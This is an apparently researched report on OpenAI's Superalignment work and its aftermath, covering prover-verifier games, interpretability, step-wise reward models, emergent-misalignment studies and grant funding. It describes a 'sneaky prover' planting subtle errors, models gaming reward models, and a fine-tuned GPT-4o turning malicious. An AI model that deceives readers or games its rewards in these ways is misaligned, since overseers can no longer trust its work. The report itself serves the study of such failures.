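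If the verifier has to stay within a certain range of the prover's size, developers will need larger verifiers as their models grow, which complicates the long-term plan. At some point the verifier could follow arguments that people can't, and satisfying it would no longer be a good sign that people could follow the solution. The experiment did not get near that point, since the contractors could easily have solved the problems themselves.

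### How strong is the evidence?

The sneaky prover's solutions seemed to become more subtle. An early solution to a problem about selling lemonade discussed the meaning of the word "lemonade" and the seller's relatives. A later solution was for a problem about two roommates splitting the cost of paint for 1,150 square feet of rooms. The sneaky prover added up the areas correctly, then divided 1,150 by the 400 square feet that a gallon covers and got 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps followed sensibly from that error, giving four gallons instead of three and a cost of $100 per roommate instead of $75.

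People also became worse at judging the sneaky solutions over the rounds, but this result comes from a small pilot study with a design flaw. Ten contractors judged the solutions from the earliest round to the latest over about a month. Fatigue or carelessness could have lowered their accuracy even if the solutions had not become harder, while practice could have raised it. The researchers disclosed the problem and marked the affected results, but the paper's abstract reports the decline without this warning.

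Two other findings depend on the same pilot, though the main finding about the helpful prover does not. One is the human evidence that a verifier as large as the prover leads to poor legibility. The other comes from a simpler form of training, which dropped the two roles and rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier. This made verifiers somewhat harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

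A more basic limitation is that the method needs correct answers, both to train the verifier and to reward the prover, so it is easiest to use on questions where people need it least. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write legibly about questions without known answers. This hope depends on generalization, as did the team's work on weak supervision, but they could not test it because they trained on only one set of easy, fairly standardized problems. They also noted that some correct judgments, such as recognizing a particular face, are hard to support in words.

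### Attempts to remove the tax

Kirchner and colleagues offered a plausible explanation for the legibility tax. The model had to use the same text to work out the answer and to explain it to a reader, and the best notes for finding an answer may not be the best way to present it. They suggested letting one model solve the problem without having to explain its work, and training another to turn the result into a readable solution.

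Kim and Lee tried this with small open models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter solver only for correctness and then left it unchanged. A second model, the translator, learned to rewrite the solver's work for a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier while keeping the final answer. The translator also had a sneaky role, as in the original game. On a set of grade-school problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translated solutions 56.9%. A model trained in a version of OpenAI's game got 22.3%.

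This nearly eliminates the loss of accuracy, but it is unclear whether it preserves legibility. Kim and Lee did not test the solutions on people and reported only that the solutions generally became shorter and more structured. The model trained in their version of the original game also lost far more accuracy than OpenAI's had, so it is a weak comparison. They acknowledged that this model could not reason before writing its solution, which might have caused much of the loss.

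Separating solving from translating also has a drawback. The translator must keep the solver's answer even when it is wrong, as it was for 43% of these problems. It then presents an incorrect solution as clearly as it can, and a reader is protected only if the flaw is still visible in the new version.

Other researchers have moved the checking from training to everyday use. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes work on "self-proving models", in which a fixed verifier designed by people queries the model about each answer. The verifier must be sound against every possible prover, which is a much stronger guarantee than OpenAI's trained verifiers could provide. But people must be able to write down the checks, which is feasible for some mathematical problems and not for most of what people ask a chatbot.

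### Verifiers in OpenAI's reasoning models

OpenAI reportedly later used verifier models to train its reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. After one of its models reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, press reports described a "universal verifier", a language model that researches and grades another model's answers. The technical details are unclear.

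If the reports are right, this verifier serves a different purpose from the one in the 2024 experiment. It is meant to judge correctness as well as possible, so it benefits from extra computing power and outside information. Kirchner and colleagues used a weak verifier because they wanted solutions that a weak reader could check. A prover can satisfy a very capable verifier with solutions that are no easier for people to follow.

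### How readable is modern reasoning?

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding correct final answers, much as in the experiment that produced unintelligible solutions, but the models' reasoning has been more legible than that experiment might suggest. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) used an AI judge to rate the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on difficult tasks. All four scored above 99% for legibility, and the judge rated no chain of thought below 50%. The paper warned that models' reasoning might not stay this legible.

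A readable chain of thought can still leave out steps that a weaker reader needs. To test for this, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito gave small models progressively longer opening portions of a larger model's reasoning, asked them to finish the problem each time, and averaged their accuracy (*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, 2026). Across about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models, the reasoning of more accurate models tended to help the small models slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 but ranked 11th for helpfulness.

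The pattern has large exceptions. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in helpfulness, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third in helpfulness, so a capable model can also be a good guide. Their reasoning was long and repetitive, while GPT-OSS-120B's was relatively concise. Roytburg and colleagues included only correct reasoning in this measure, and finishing a correct solution is a different task from spotting a mistake in a wrong one. They found some evidence that the two are related in math and logic, but less so for questions that depend on facts.

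These studies used AI models as the readers. Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested people on six ways of presenting a model's reasoning. Participants preferred formats that laid out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but a simple chain of thought helped them verify the answer better. With the formats they preferred, they more often reported errors in correct reasoning, and they placed a lot of trust in those formats while being less willing to check them. This is a good reason to measure legibility as Kirchner and colleagues did, by how accurately people judge solutions, because training a model on readers' preferences could easily produce explanations that people like but don't check.

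The prose that models write for users may be getting harder to read too. *AI writing has become harder to read* (Physics arXiv Blog, October 2026) describes research by Thomas Hikaru Clark, Matias Martin and Kyle Mahowald, who found that AI-written text relies more than human writing on dense grammatical constructions known to slow readers down. They suspect the cause is that companies increasingly train models to be correct and efficient, with less attention to whether people understand them. If so, this would be a milder form of what happened to the math solutions in 2024.

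Some reasoning may not appear as text. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual sequence of steps. Developers could still train such a model to write a legible solution afterward. Kirchner and colleagues call a solution legible if a reader can tell whether it is correct, even if it doesn't describe how the model found it.

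## What did the work on models' internals and reasoning steps add?

Critiques and legible solutions help people judge what a model writes, but they are less useful if the writing doesn't reflect what the model is doing. OpenAI therefore also wanted to study the network's internals. By mid-2024 it had published two large studies of models' internals and two of reward models. Only one of the four, on sparse autoencoders, came from the Superalignment team. The team seems to have published very little about its promised stress tests on misaligned models.

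### Explaining neurons with GPT-4

A neuron in a language model outputs a number, its activation, for every token the model reads. Researchers can work out what a neuron responds to by reading the text that activates it, but a large network has too many neurons for people to examine this way. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to explain the neurons instead. The work came from the alignment group that Leike ran before Superalignment. OpenAI published it in May 2023 as part of the plan's third pillar, automating alignment research.

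The method has three steps:

1. **Explain.** GPT-4 sees the excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, with the activation on each token, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 sees only the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of some other text.
3. **Score.** The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1.

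The researchers applied this to all 307,200 neurons of the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. OpenAI reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly and that, although over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, most of the neurons these described were not very interesting. The average score in one layer was 0.147 (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). Scores rose slowly as the explaining model improved but fell sharply as the explained model grew. OpenAI liked the method because it should keep pace with AI development, so the lower scores on larger models are a bad sign.

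Even high-scoring explanations were often inaccurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. The neurons activated on 64% of the texts that fit their explanations, and the explanations covered only 50% of the texts that activated the neurons. One neuron that supposedly responded to days of the week did not activate on "Thursday".

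The scoring missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000", but its explanation is "2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", the chance that one of the five random excerpts exposes the mistake is only about 5% (1 − 0.99⁵).

Huang and colleagues also replaced a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another, using sentences such as "The year after 2023 is". If the neuron represented the year, the model's answer should have changed to match the other input. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations suggested.

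Single neurons are hard to explain partly because they often respond to several unrelated things, so Bills and colleagues also searched for combinations of neurons that were easier to explain. In one layer, the average score was 0.147 for single neurons and 0.718 for these combinations, but the search had selected the combinations for scoring well.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder finds such combinations without needing an explanation first. It is a small network that takes the activations at one point in a language model, represents them with a few "features" from a very large set, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from those few. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one concept, since any one sentence involves only a few of the concepts a model has learned.

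Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this work in Superalignment's interpretability team. OpenAI published it in June 2024, three weeks after news of the team's end. Their autoencoder computes

z = TopK(W(x − b))

x̂ = Vz + b

where x is the list of activations, W turns it into one number per feature, and x̂ is the reconstruction. TopK keeps the k largest of those numbers and sets the rest to zero. With four features valued at 5, 3, 0.4 and 0.2 and k = 2, only the 5 and the 3 survive. V then turns the surviving features back into activations, and training makes the squared difference between x and x̂ as small as possible.

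Earlier autoencoders limited the number of active features by penalizing their total activation. The penalty also pushed every activation toward zero, and researchers had to tune it to get the sparsity they wanted. With TopK, they set the number of active features directly by choosing k. Many features also stopped activating during training, up to 90% without precautions. With a better starting point and an extra training term, only 7% stopped activating in the largest autoencoder, which had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's activity.

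Some features were easy to recognize, such as one for phrases about people or things being flawed. But when Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's original activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. By an older measure, the autoencoder preserved 98.2% of performance, but that measure compares the reconstruction with wiping out the activations entirely, which is so damaging that even a poor reconstruction looks good.

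OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledged that many features had no clear pattern and that a full map of a leading model might need billions or trillions of features. Identifying a feature also does not show how the model computed it or what the model does with it next. The work was still far from the automated search the Superalignment plan called for.

### Are the features useful?

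In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse autoencoders could help detect prompts with a harmful purpose, including those that used a jailbreak, a trick for getting around a model's safety training. A linear probe on the model's ordinary activations was nearly perfect, even on types of jailbreak it had not seen. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks.

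Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction also did worse than probes trained on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had thrown away relevant information, though the model may have no single concept of harmful intent for an autoencoder to find. The features did help the team notice flaws in its data, such as harmless prompts that were formatted differently from harmful ones. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) got similar results with simpler methods, even for finding flaws like these.

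Smith and colleagues gave the research a lower priority, though they still expected autoencoders to be useful for investigating unexplained failures. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained that by December 2025 their team had given up on fully reverse-engineering models in favor of work it could test against concrete safety goals. Anthropic has been less pessimistic, and a June post in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still calls sparse autoencoders a valuable tool. Sparse autoencoders look better suited to suggesting what might be wrong with a model than to monitoring for a problem developers can already define, for which a probe is more accurate and takes less compute.

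OpenAI has also tried making models easier to understand from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, November 2025) described small models trained so that most of their weights, the connections between neurons, were zero. The sparsest kept about one weight in a thousand. On 20 simple Python tasks, the part of the network that performed each task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers could draw the whole mechanism for closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark with 12 nodes and 9 connections.

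They also found that one model detected nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. They predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and fool the model, and it did. Predicting a new failure is much stronger evidence of understanding than giving a plausible description of a neuron. But these models are extremely inefficient to train, and the researchers thought the models were unlikely ever to match leading ones. Early attempts to use them to explain ordinary models gave only preliminary results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) has since extended the analysis to single weights.

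### Rewarding each step

Researchers can also study how a model reaches an answer by checking the reasoning it writes down. A reward model for math problems can be trained on the final answer alone (outcome supervision) or on a judgment of every step (process supervision). Only process supervision penalizes a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, May 2023) compared training reward models with feedback on each reasoning step and with feedback on only the final answer. It came from a wider group at OpenAI that included Leike, Schulman and Sutskever. Contractors labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a GPT-4 model, and the researchers used the labels to train a reward model to predict whether each step was correct. The reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each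 step was correct, so three steps rated 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 gave about 0.41. The researchers then used it to choose the best of many solutions to each problem.

The solutions chosen by step were correct on 78.2% of 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. The researchers also used exams released after they had compiled the pretraining data, so GPT-4 could not have seen the questions. The table shows how often each method picked a correct solution out of 100:

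| Exam | Questions | Final-answer rewards | Step rewards | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 68.9% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 68.9% | 80.0% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 77.8% | 86.7% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10/12 | 84 | 49.1% | 53.2% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 63.8% | 72.9% | 61.3% |

The comparison was not quite fair because the two reward models had trained on different solutions. The labelers had mostly seen wrong solutions that an earlier reward model had rated highly, and the researchers estimated that this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as efficient. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues used their best reward model to do the labeling instead of people, and trained smaller reward models on identical solutions. The models trained on step-by-step feedback still did clearly better. Earlier work on grade-school math had found the two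 methods about equally accurate, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to that work's use of much less step-by-step feedback.

They called this a "negative alignment tax" because rewarding reasoning that people approve of also gave better results. That would have been very good news for the plan, but they used the reward model only to choose among finished solutions and never used it to train a model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step rewards can learn to exploit the reward model's flaws without reasoning any better. Most developers of reasoning models have not adopted the safer method.

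Step checkers also typically fail on math harder than the standard collections and do worse than a language model asked to critique each step, according to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025). Human labels for every step are expensive. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids them by rewarding a checker only for its verdict on the whole solution, which also improves its judgment of the steps. Researchers have applied step checking outside math too, for example to laboratory protocols in *BioPRM* (2026). *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned checker with fixed rules that a program can apply to each step, because any learned checker can be gamed.

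*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), an OpenAI paper published two months after the alignment plan, had measured this kind of gaming. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model replaced them and labeled data for smaller ones. As a language model optimized its answers for a small reward model, its score there kept rising, but its score from the large one rose and then fell. When the small reward model simply picks the best of many answers, the large model's score follows d(α − βd), where d is how far the answers have moved from the original model's (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks at d = 2 and returns to its starting level at d = 4. With reinforcement learning, it follows d(α − β log d). Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem,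 though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the experiment gave no explicit law for the amount of data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the second formula also fits training methods with no separate reward model. The experiment left out errors in human judgment, so it probably understates the problem for tasks that people can't judge.

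### Tests on deliberately misaligned models

A forum reply on behalf of OpenAI's team listed adversarial training and testing among the core parts of the Superalignment plan. But the team's main papers, on weak-to-strong generalization, provers and verifiers, and sparse autoencoders, report no stress test of the whole pipeline on deliberately misaligned models. The closest test used the sneaky prover, a model prompted to deceive, and it covered only one method on grade-school math.

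OpenAI published work closer to the original idea in June 2025, a year after the team disbanded. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied an effect that other researchers had discovered, in which training a model to do one narrow thing badly can make it behave maliciously in general. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in a single field. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

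The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare the activity of 2.1 million features before and after the fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most to see how the model's behavior changed. A feature they called a "toxic persona" had the greatest effect. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it suppressed such answers in the misaligned models. Its activity also distinguished the misaligned models from the others, sometimes before ordinary tests showed anything wrong. In one case, further training on 200 harmless examples removed the misalignment completely.

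This is the best evidence from OpenAI that sparse autoencoders can help with a real alignment problem, because the researchers didn't have to know in advance which concept to look for. But it was an easy stress test. Unlike the models Leike had in mind, these did not try to hide their misalignment, and the researchers found the feature by comparing the original model with ones they already knew to be misaligned.

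*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) repeated the analysis on several models. In all of them, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play grew stronger, while those for refusal and empathy weakened. But most of the features with the largest changes had no apparent connection to alignment, so someone still had to sort through them. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the persona inside a model before any harmful training and then intervened on it. If that approach holds up, developers could look for a dangerous persona without needing a misaligned model for comparison.

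## What did the $10 million in fast grants pay for?

OpenAI also paid people outside the company to work on the Superalignment team's problems. On December 14, 2023, it launched a $10 million grant program with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. Tax records show that about half of the money went to 13 American institutions, nearly all of them academic, but the results of their research are much harder to trace.

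### What OpenAI offered

OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* offered $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half of it a stipend and half for computing power and other research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI said it was especially keen to bring new people into the field. Applications were due February 18, 2024, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks. Aschenbrenner (2023), in *Superalignment Fast Grants*, thanked Schmidt for his support.

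A few days before the launch, Burns told other researchers in a talk that OpenAI would give $7 million in grants for all areas of superalignment, plus more than $2 million in prizes for the best work building on the weak-to-strong paper over the following year. OpenAI then dropped the prizes and moved the money into the grants. This was probably an improvement, since a prize does little for someone who can't afford to start the research, and these prizes would have rewarded only one line of work.

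Burns also thought newcomers could help because weak-to-strong experiments did not need a huge amount of computing power and were more like ordinary machine learning than any other alignment research he knew of. He thought other researchers could do much better than his own team had.

OpenAI named three main areas and asked a question or two about each:

- Weak-to-strong generalization: Can researchers understand and control how strong models generalize from weak supervision?
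- Interpretability: How can researchers understand a model's internals, and could they use that understanding to build a lie detector for AI?
- Scalable oversight: How can AI systems help people evaluate what other AI systems produce on complex tasks?

It also welcomed proposals on honesty, adversarial robustness, ways of testing models, and the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought, meaning whether the reasoning it writes down reflects how it reached its answer. The list covered most of the Superalignment plan.

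The terms were generous to researchers and required little paperwork. OpenAI's *Indirect costs / overhead policy* capped university overhead, such as buildings and administration, at 10% of a project's direct costs, so at least about $864,000 of a $950,000 grant would go to the research itself. OpenAI aimed to transfer the money within a month of preliminary approval, though it might pay some longer grants in yearly installments after a brief review. The University of Technology Sydney's notice *OpenAI Superalignment Fast Grants* gave the usual term as one to two years.

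In return, recipients had to email OpenAI a short update every quarter and make their results public at the end. OpenAI promised to invite them to a Slack workspace with its researchers and planned to hold office hours, according to OpenAI's *Do you have any advice for my grant application?*. OpenAI hoped to pay the research half of each fellowship directly to the student, so that the student, not the university, would decide how to spend it. It also hoped to continue the fellowships if the first year went well.

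### Who paid?

OpenAI did not say in its announcement how it and Schmidt had divided the cost. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024, OpenAI's nonprofit parent reported receiving $5.02 million in contributions in 2023, compared with less than $5,000 in each of 2021, 2022 and 2024. The 2023 figure is almost exactly half of $10 million, which would fit an even split with Schmidt. But the nonprofit did not name the donor on the return, and the money may have had nothing to do with the fast grants.

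### Who received the money?

The nonprofit gave away $7,610,333 in 2024. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, a page on a commercial site for grant seekers, reproduces its list of recipients. Fourteen of the payments have the label "Superalignment Research Grant":

| Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University | $950,000 |
| UC Berkeley | $950,000 |
| Stanford University | $524,000 |
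| Harvard University | $518,000 |
| Princeton University | $420,000 |
| University of Michigan (two grants) | $272,000 |
| EleutherAI | $250,000 |
| Toyota Technological Institute, Chicago | $230,000 |
| University of Virginia | $200,000 |
| University of Texas at Austin | $180,000 |
| Cornell University | $150,000 |
| University of Pennsylvania | $150,000 |
| Washington University in St. Louis | $133,000 |
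| **Total** | **$4,927,000** |

Kindora appears to misdate these payments as 2025. All the grants it lists under that year, including those for other purposes, add up to exactly the total the nonprofit reported for 2024.

Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley together received 39% of the money, and the five universities with the largest totals received 68%. No payment reached half of the $2 million maximum, and the median was $215,000. EleutherAI was the only non-academic recipient.

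A single payment could have covered several projects, so the number of projects may differ from the number of payments. Cornell and Pennsylvania each received exactly the value of a fellowship, so OpenAI may have paid for fellowships through those universities, but both payments have the same label as the others.

That leaves about $5.1 million of the announced $10 million unaccounted for. The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or foreign recipients in 2024, although OpenAI had invited individuals to apply and wanted to pay students directly. OpenAI's commercial arm or Schmidt may have paid for those grants, and some installments may have been due after 2024. OpenAI may also have awarded less than it announced. The number of applicants and the total number of awards are unclear, so the program's selectivity cannot be calculated.

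### What did the research find?

All 14 payments on the list have the same label, with no project title or researcher's name. EleutherAI, for example, worked on weak-to-strong generalization, but the list does not show whether its $250,000 paid for that work. Acknowledgments in research papers are another way to trace the grants, though they can be hard to interpret.

One example is the long survey *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*. One contributor, identified by the initials RS, acknowledged an OpenAI Superalignment grant and support from Stanford Data Science. Other contributors acknowledged the U.S. National Science Foundation, Google, Open Philanthropy and several other funders. The survey appeared in July 2024, about four months after OpenAI was due to notify successful applicants, so the grant probably paid for at most a small part of the work.

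The survey is also weak evidence that the program advanced the research OpenAI had asked for, because it identifies problems for other people to solve and covers governance, which was not among the areas OpenAI had named. Funding one contributor to a broad survey is very different from paying a lab to develop a lie detector, though it may still be worthwhile.

### What happened after May 2024?

If OpenAI kept to its timetable, applicants heard back by mid-March 2024 and grantees were paid by mid-April, a month before the company dissolved the Superalignment team. The tax return confirms that the nonprofit paid its grants that year but does not break the payments down by month. Researchers who already had the money could presumably carry on without the team. Those paid in yearly installments were less secure, since they still had to pass a review.

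The promised contact with OpenAI's researchers was more vulnerable. Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike, Sutskever and Burns were among the 18 people OpenAI credited on the launch announcement, and all five had left by August 2024, when even the one-year fellowships were less than half over. Aschenbrenner, who said he had made the program happen, lost his job in April, around the time the first payments were due.

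It is unclear whether OpenAI held the office hours, offered the fellowships again, or had anyone evaluate the program. Because OpenAI wanted to attract newcomers, a useful evaluation would need to find out more than the number of papers. It would also need to establish how many recipients were new to alignment, how many stayed, and how many would have done the same research without the grant. OpenAI should have some material to start with, because it required every recipient to submit a final write-up.

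### OpenAI's later grants

The nonprofit's 2024 grants also included $1 million for an "AI Safety Fund," apparently the one described in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that OpenAI helped found. The fund chose the announced projects from more than 100 proposals, and several of the projects test for dangerous abilities. One compares how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools, and another tests whether AI agents can perform tasks that would enable large-scale harm. Such tests can help a company decide whether a model is safe to release, but they don't address how to align a model that people can't evaluate.

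Since then, OpenAI's largest known grant for outside alignment research has gone to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. OpenAI committed $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the fund's £27 million, in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, one of Eric Schmidt's philanthropies.

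The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals, and 60 received funding. The institute published the full list of recipients, which makes this program much easier to follow than the fast grants.

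The institute described three of the projects in detail:

- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is developing a system called Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, with the two communicating in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. This resembles OpenAI's prover-verifier work, but LawZero also trains the checker to act as little as possible on goals of its own, to reduce the risk of deception.
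- Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI. They are studying how a system's behavior adapts to its users over time, and what happens when developers design it to forget some of what it has learned.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method designed to make the outcome of training follow a known probability distribution. Developers currently find it hard to predict which of many possible solutions training will reach. The researchers want to find out whether greater predictability would help developers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

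Only the first of these is close to what OpenAI had asked for in 2023. The fast grants had invited outsiders to work on the Superalignment team's agenda, but OpenAI now said it wanted to support ideas that might not fit any one company's plans. It argued that AI companies are best placed to do research that requires leading models and a lot of computing power, while independent researchers can explore theories that would still matter if today's main methods stopped working. It also left the choice of projects entirely to the institute.

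This is a sensible division of labor, and it protects the research from changes at OpenAI better than the fast grants did, because recipients do not depend on a particular team at the company for advice or for approval of their next payment. But the fast grants were meant to put outside researchers in regular contact with the people who trained OpenAI's models, and a donation to someone else's fund does not do that.

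OpenAI returned to funding individuals directly in 2026. On April 6, OpenAI (2026) announced the OpenAI Safety Fellowship, a pilot program for outside researchers, engineers and practitioners that runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. It lasts less than five months, while the 2023 fellowships lasted a year. It is also broader, covering the safety of existing systems as well as future ones, and its priority areas include ethics, privacy, serious misuse and the oversight of AI agents.

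The timing of the announcement drew some suspicion. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026) noted that it came hours after *The New Yorker* published an investigation of OpenAI. The magazine reported that the company had dissolved its superalignment and AGI-readiness teams and had dropped safety from the most significant activities listed on its tax filings. A program like this takes more than a few hours to prepare, but OpenAI could have chosen when to announce it. The 2024 tax return partly supports the magazine's point about the filings. Its one-sentence summary of the nonprofit's mission and activities omits safety, but its longer account of the year's work mentions grants for alignment and safety research.

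## Who carried the work on after the team dissolved?

Most of the work continued at Anthropic and at OpenAI itself. Anthropic, a rival AI company, hired Leike and other former OpenAI researchers and took up weak-to-strong generalization. OpenAI kept several people who had worked on critiques and interpretability, and it still aimed to automate alignment research. By 2026, however, it checked whether a model was aligned mainly by reading the model's reasoning, which had not been part of the 2022 plan.

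### Where the researchers went

Some projects lost a much larger share of their authors than others. The weak-to-strong paper had 12 authors, and at least seven of them (Burns, Izmailov, Kirchner, Aschenbrenner, Leike, Sutskever and Wu) had left OpenAI by the end of August 2024. The prover-verifier paper had six authors, and four of them had left by then too. But when McAleese and colleagues published the CriticGPT paper in June 2024, only one of its six authors, Leike, had left. Kokotajlo told Fortune that resignations had cut the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI from about 30 to about 16.

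The table shows what some of the main researchers did next.

| Researcher | Earlier work at OpenAI | Next known position | Work there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Co-led Superalignment | Anthropic, from May 2024 | Scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, automated alignment research |
| Ilya Sutskever | Co-led Superalignment | Safe Superintelligence, his own company | Superintelligence |
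| John Schulman | 2022 alignment plan | Anthropic, from August 2024 | Alignment |
| Pavel Izmailov | Weak-to-strong generalization | xAI, then Anthropic | Scalable oversight (at Anthropic) |
| Leo Gao | Weak-to-strong generalization, sparse autoencoders | Still at OpenAI in November 2025 | Interpretability |
| Tom Dupré la Tour | Sparse autoencoders | Still at OpenAI in June 2025 | Interpretability of misaligned models |
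| Maja Trębacz | CriticGPT | Still at OpenAI in December 2025 | Automated code review |
| Evgenia Nitishinskaya | CriticGPT | Still at OpenAI in July 2026 | Measuring reward-seeking |
| William Saunders | 2022 critique experiment | Senate witness in 2024 | Public warnings about AI companies |

Leike moved fastest, announcing within two weeks of resigning that he had joined Anthropic to do much the same work as before. The Verge's *OpenAI researcher who resigned over safety concerns joins Anthropic* quotes his plan to "work on scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization, and automated alignment research".

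Schulman followed in August. He said he wanted "to deepen my focus on AI alignment" and return to hands-on technical work, according to Fortune (2024). Unlike Leike, he left without criticizing OpenAI and wrote that he was confident his old teams would thrive without him.

OpenAI fired Izmailov in April 2024. According to Gizmodo, he was on the company's reasoning team at the time and had also spent time on safety. He then listed xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, as his employer, and later changed this to Anthropic. His CV described his work at Anthropic as scalable oversight.

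Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a competitor to OpenAI. Citing an unnamed source, Cai and Hu (2025) reported that its investors include Alphabet and Nvidia. The company's name echoes the Superalignment team's goal, but it is unclear whether Sutskever uses any of the team's methods.

A few former employees warned the public instead of doing more research. Saunders testified before a Senate subcommittee, and Kokotajlo, who had not led the team, spoke to reporters about the loss of safety staff. Unlike outside critics of the 2022 plan, both could describe from experience how OpenAI worked.

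### Where each line of research continued

Work on critiques continued mainly at OpenAI. Trębacz went from CriticGPT to the code reviewer in Codex, which she presented in a 2025 talk as "scalable oversight in practice". Her team also tested the central claim of Leike's 2022 argument, that checking work is easier than doing it. The reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs even with a small fraction of the computation used to write the code, which supports Leike's claim, at least for code.

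But as Trębacz and colleagues cut the reviewer's computation in the same test, its performance fell faster on code written by Codex than on code written by people. They suggested that the two kinds of code may differ in how hard they are to verify. The test also included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it did not cover bugs that both people and the reviewer miss. Outside OpenAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a critic to train its mathematical proof system, DeepSeekMath-V2.

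Work on **weak-to-strong generalization** moved to Anthropic with Leike. The clearest product so far is the 2026 study from the Anthropic Fellows program, in which AI agents far outperformed earlier methods on chat preferences. Anthropic presented it as an attempt to answer both whether models can help align themselves and how people can supervise models smarter than they are. EleutherAI and university theorists also worked on the method, but OpenAI seems to have published little more about it under that name.

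No group has clearly taken over the work on **legibility**. Kirchner, one of the two lead authors on the prover-verifier paper, left within weeks of its publication. Researchers elsewhere took up parts of the problem. For example, Kim and Lee separated solving from explaining, and Roytburg and colleagues tested whether small models could follow a larger model's reasoning.

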